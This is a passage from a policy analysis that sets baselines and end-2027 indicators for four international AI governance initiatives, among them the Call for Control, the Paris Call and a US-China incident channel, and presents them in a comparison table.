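The indicators need a starting point as well as a target. The Call for Control starts from zero, because Schwab and colleagues found no law outside the EU that required evaluation as of July 2026. If several signatories have such laws by the end of 2027 and similar non-signatories do not, the Call may have helped. If both groups have such laws, the summer's incidents are a better explanation. The Paris repository and the Bridgetown investments also start from roughly zero, although donors may relabel money they had already planned to spend. The channel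 between Washington and Beijing will be the hardest to check, because only the two governments will have the data.

| Initiative | Output | Outcome by early December 2026 | Impact to look for | Indicator for the end of 2027 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | A one-page text with 22 initial signatories | No law or institution clearly due to it | Fewer dangerous models released untested | Number of signatory countries outside the EU that legally require testing before release | Their laws, and those of similar countries that did not sign |
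| Paris Call | A declaration by six confirmed governments and about ten companies | No confirmed change in testing | Fewer serious flaws discovered only after release | Share of the signatory companies' new frontier models with results in the public repository | The repository and a list of the companies' releases |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | An appeal for investment in the Global South | No donor named in the text | Less damage from AI incidents in poorer countries | Money paid out, not just pledged, for AI skills and equipment | Donors' budgets and the accounts of any fund |
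| US-China incident channel | An agreement to set it up | Not yet working in mid-November | Fewer AI incidents mistaken for attacks | Median time to a substantive answer in at least four unannounced tests | A log of the tests that both governments agree to publish |
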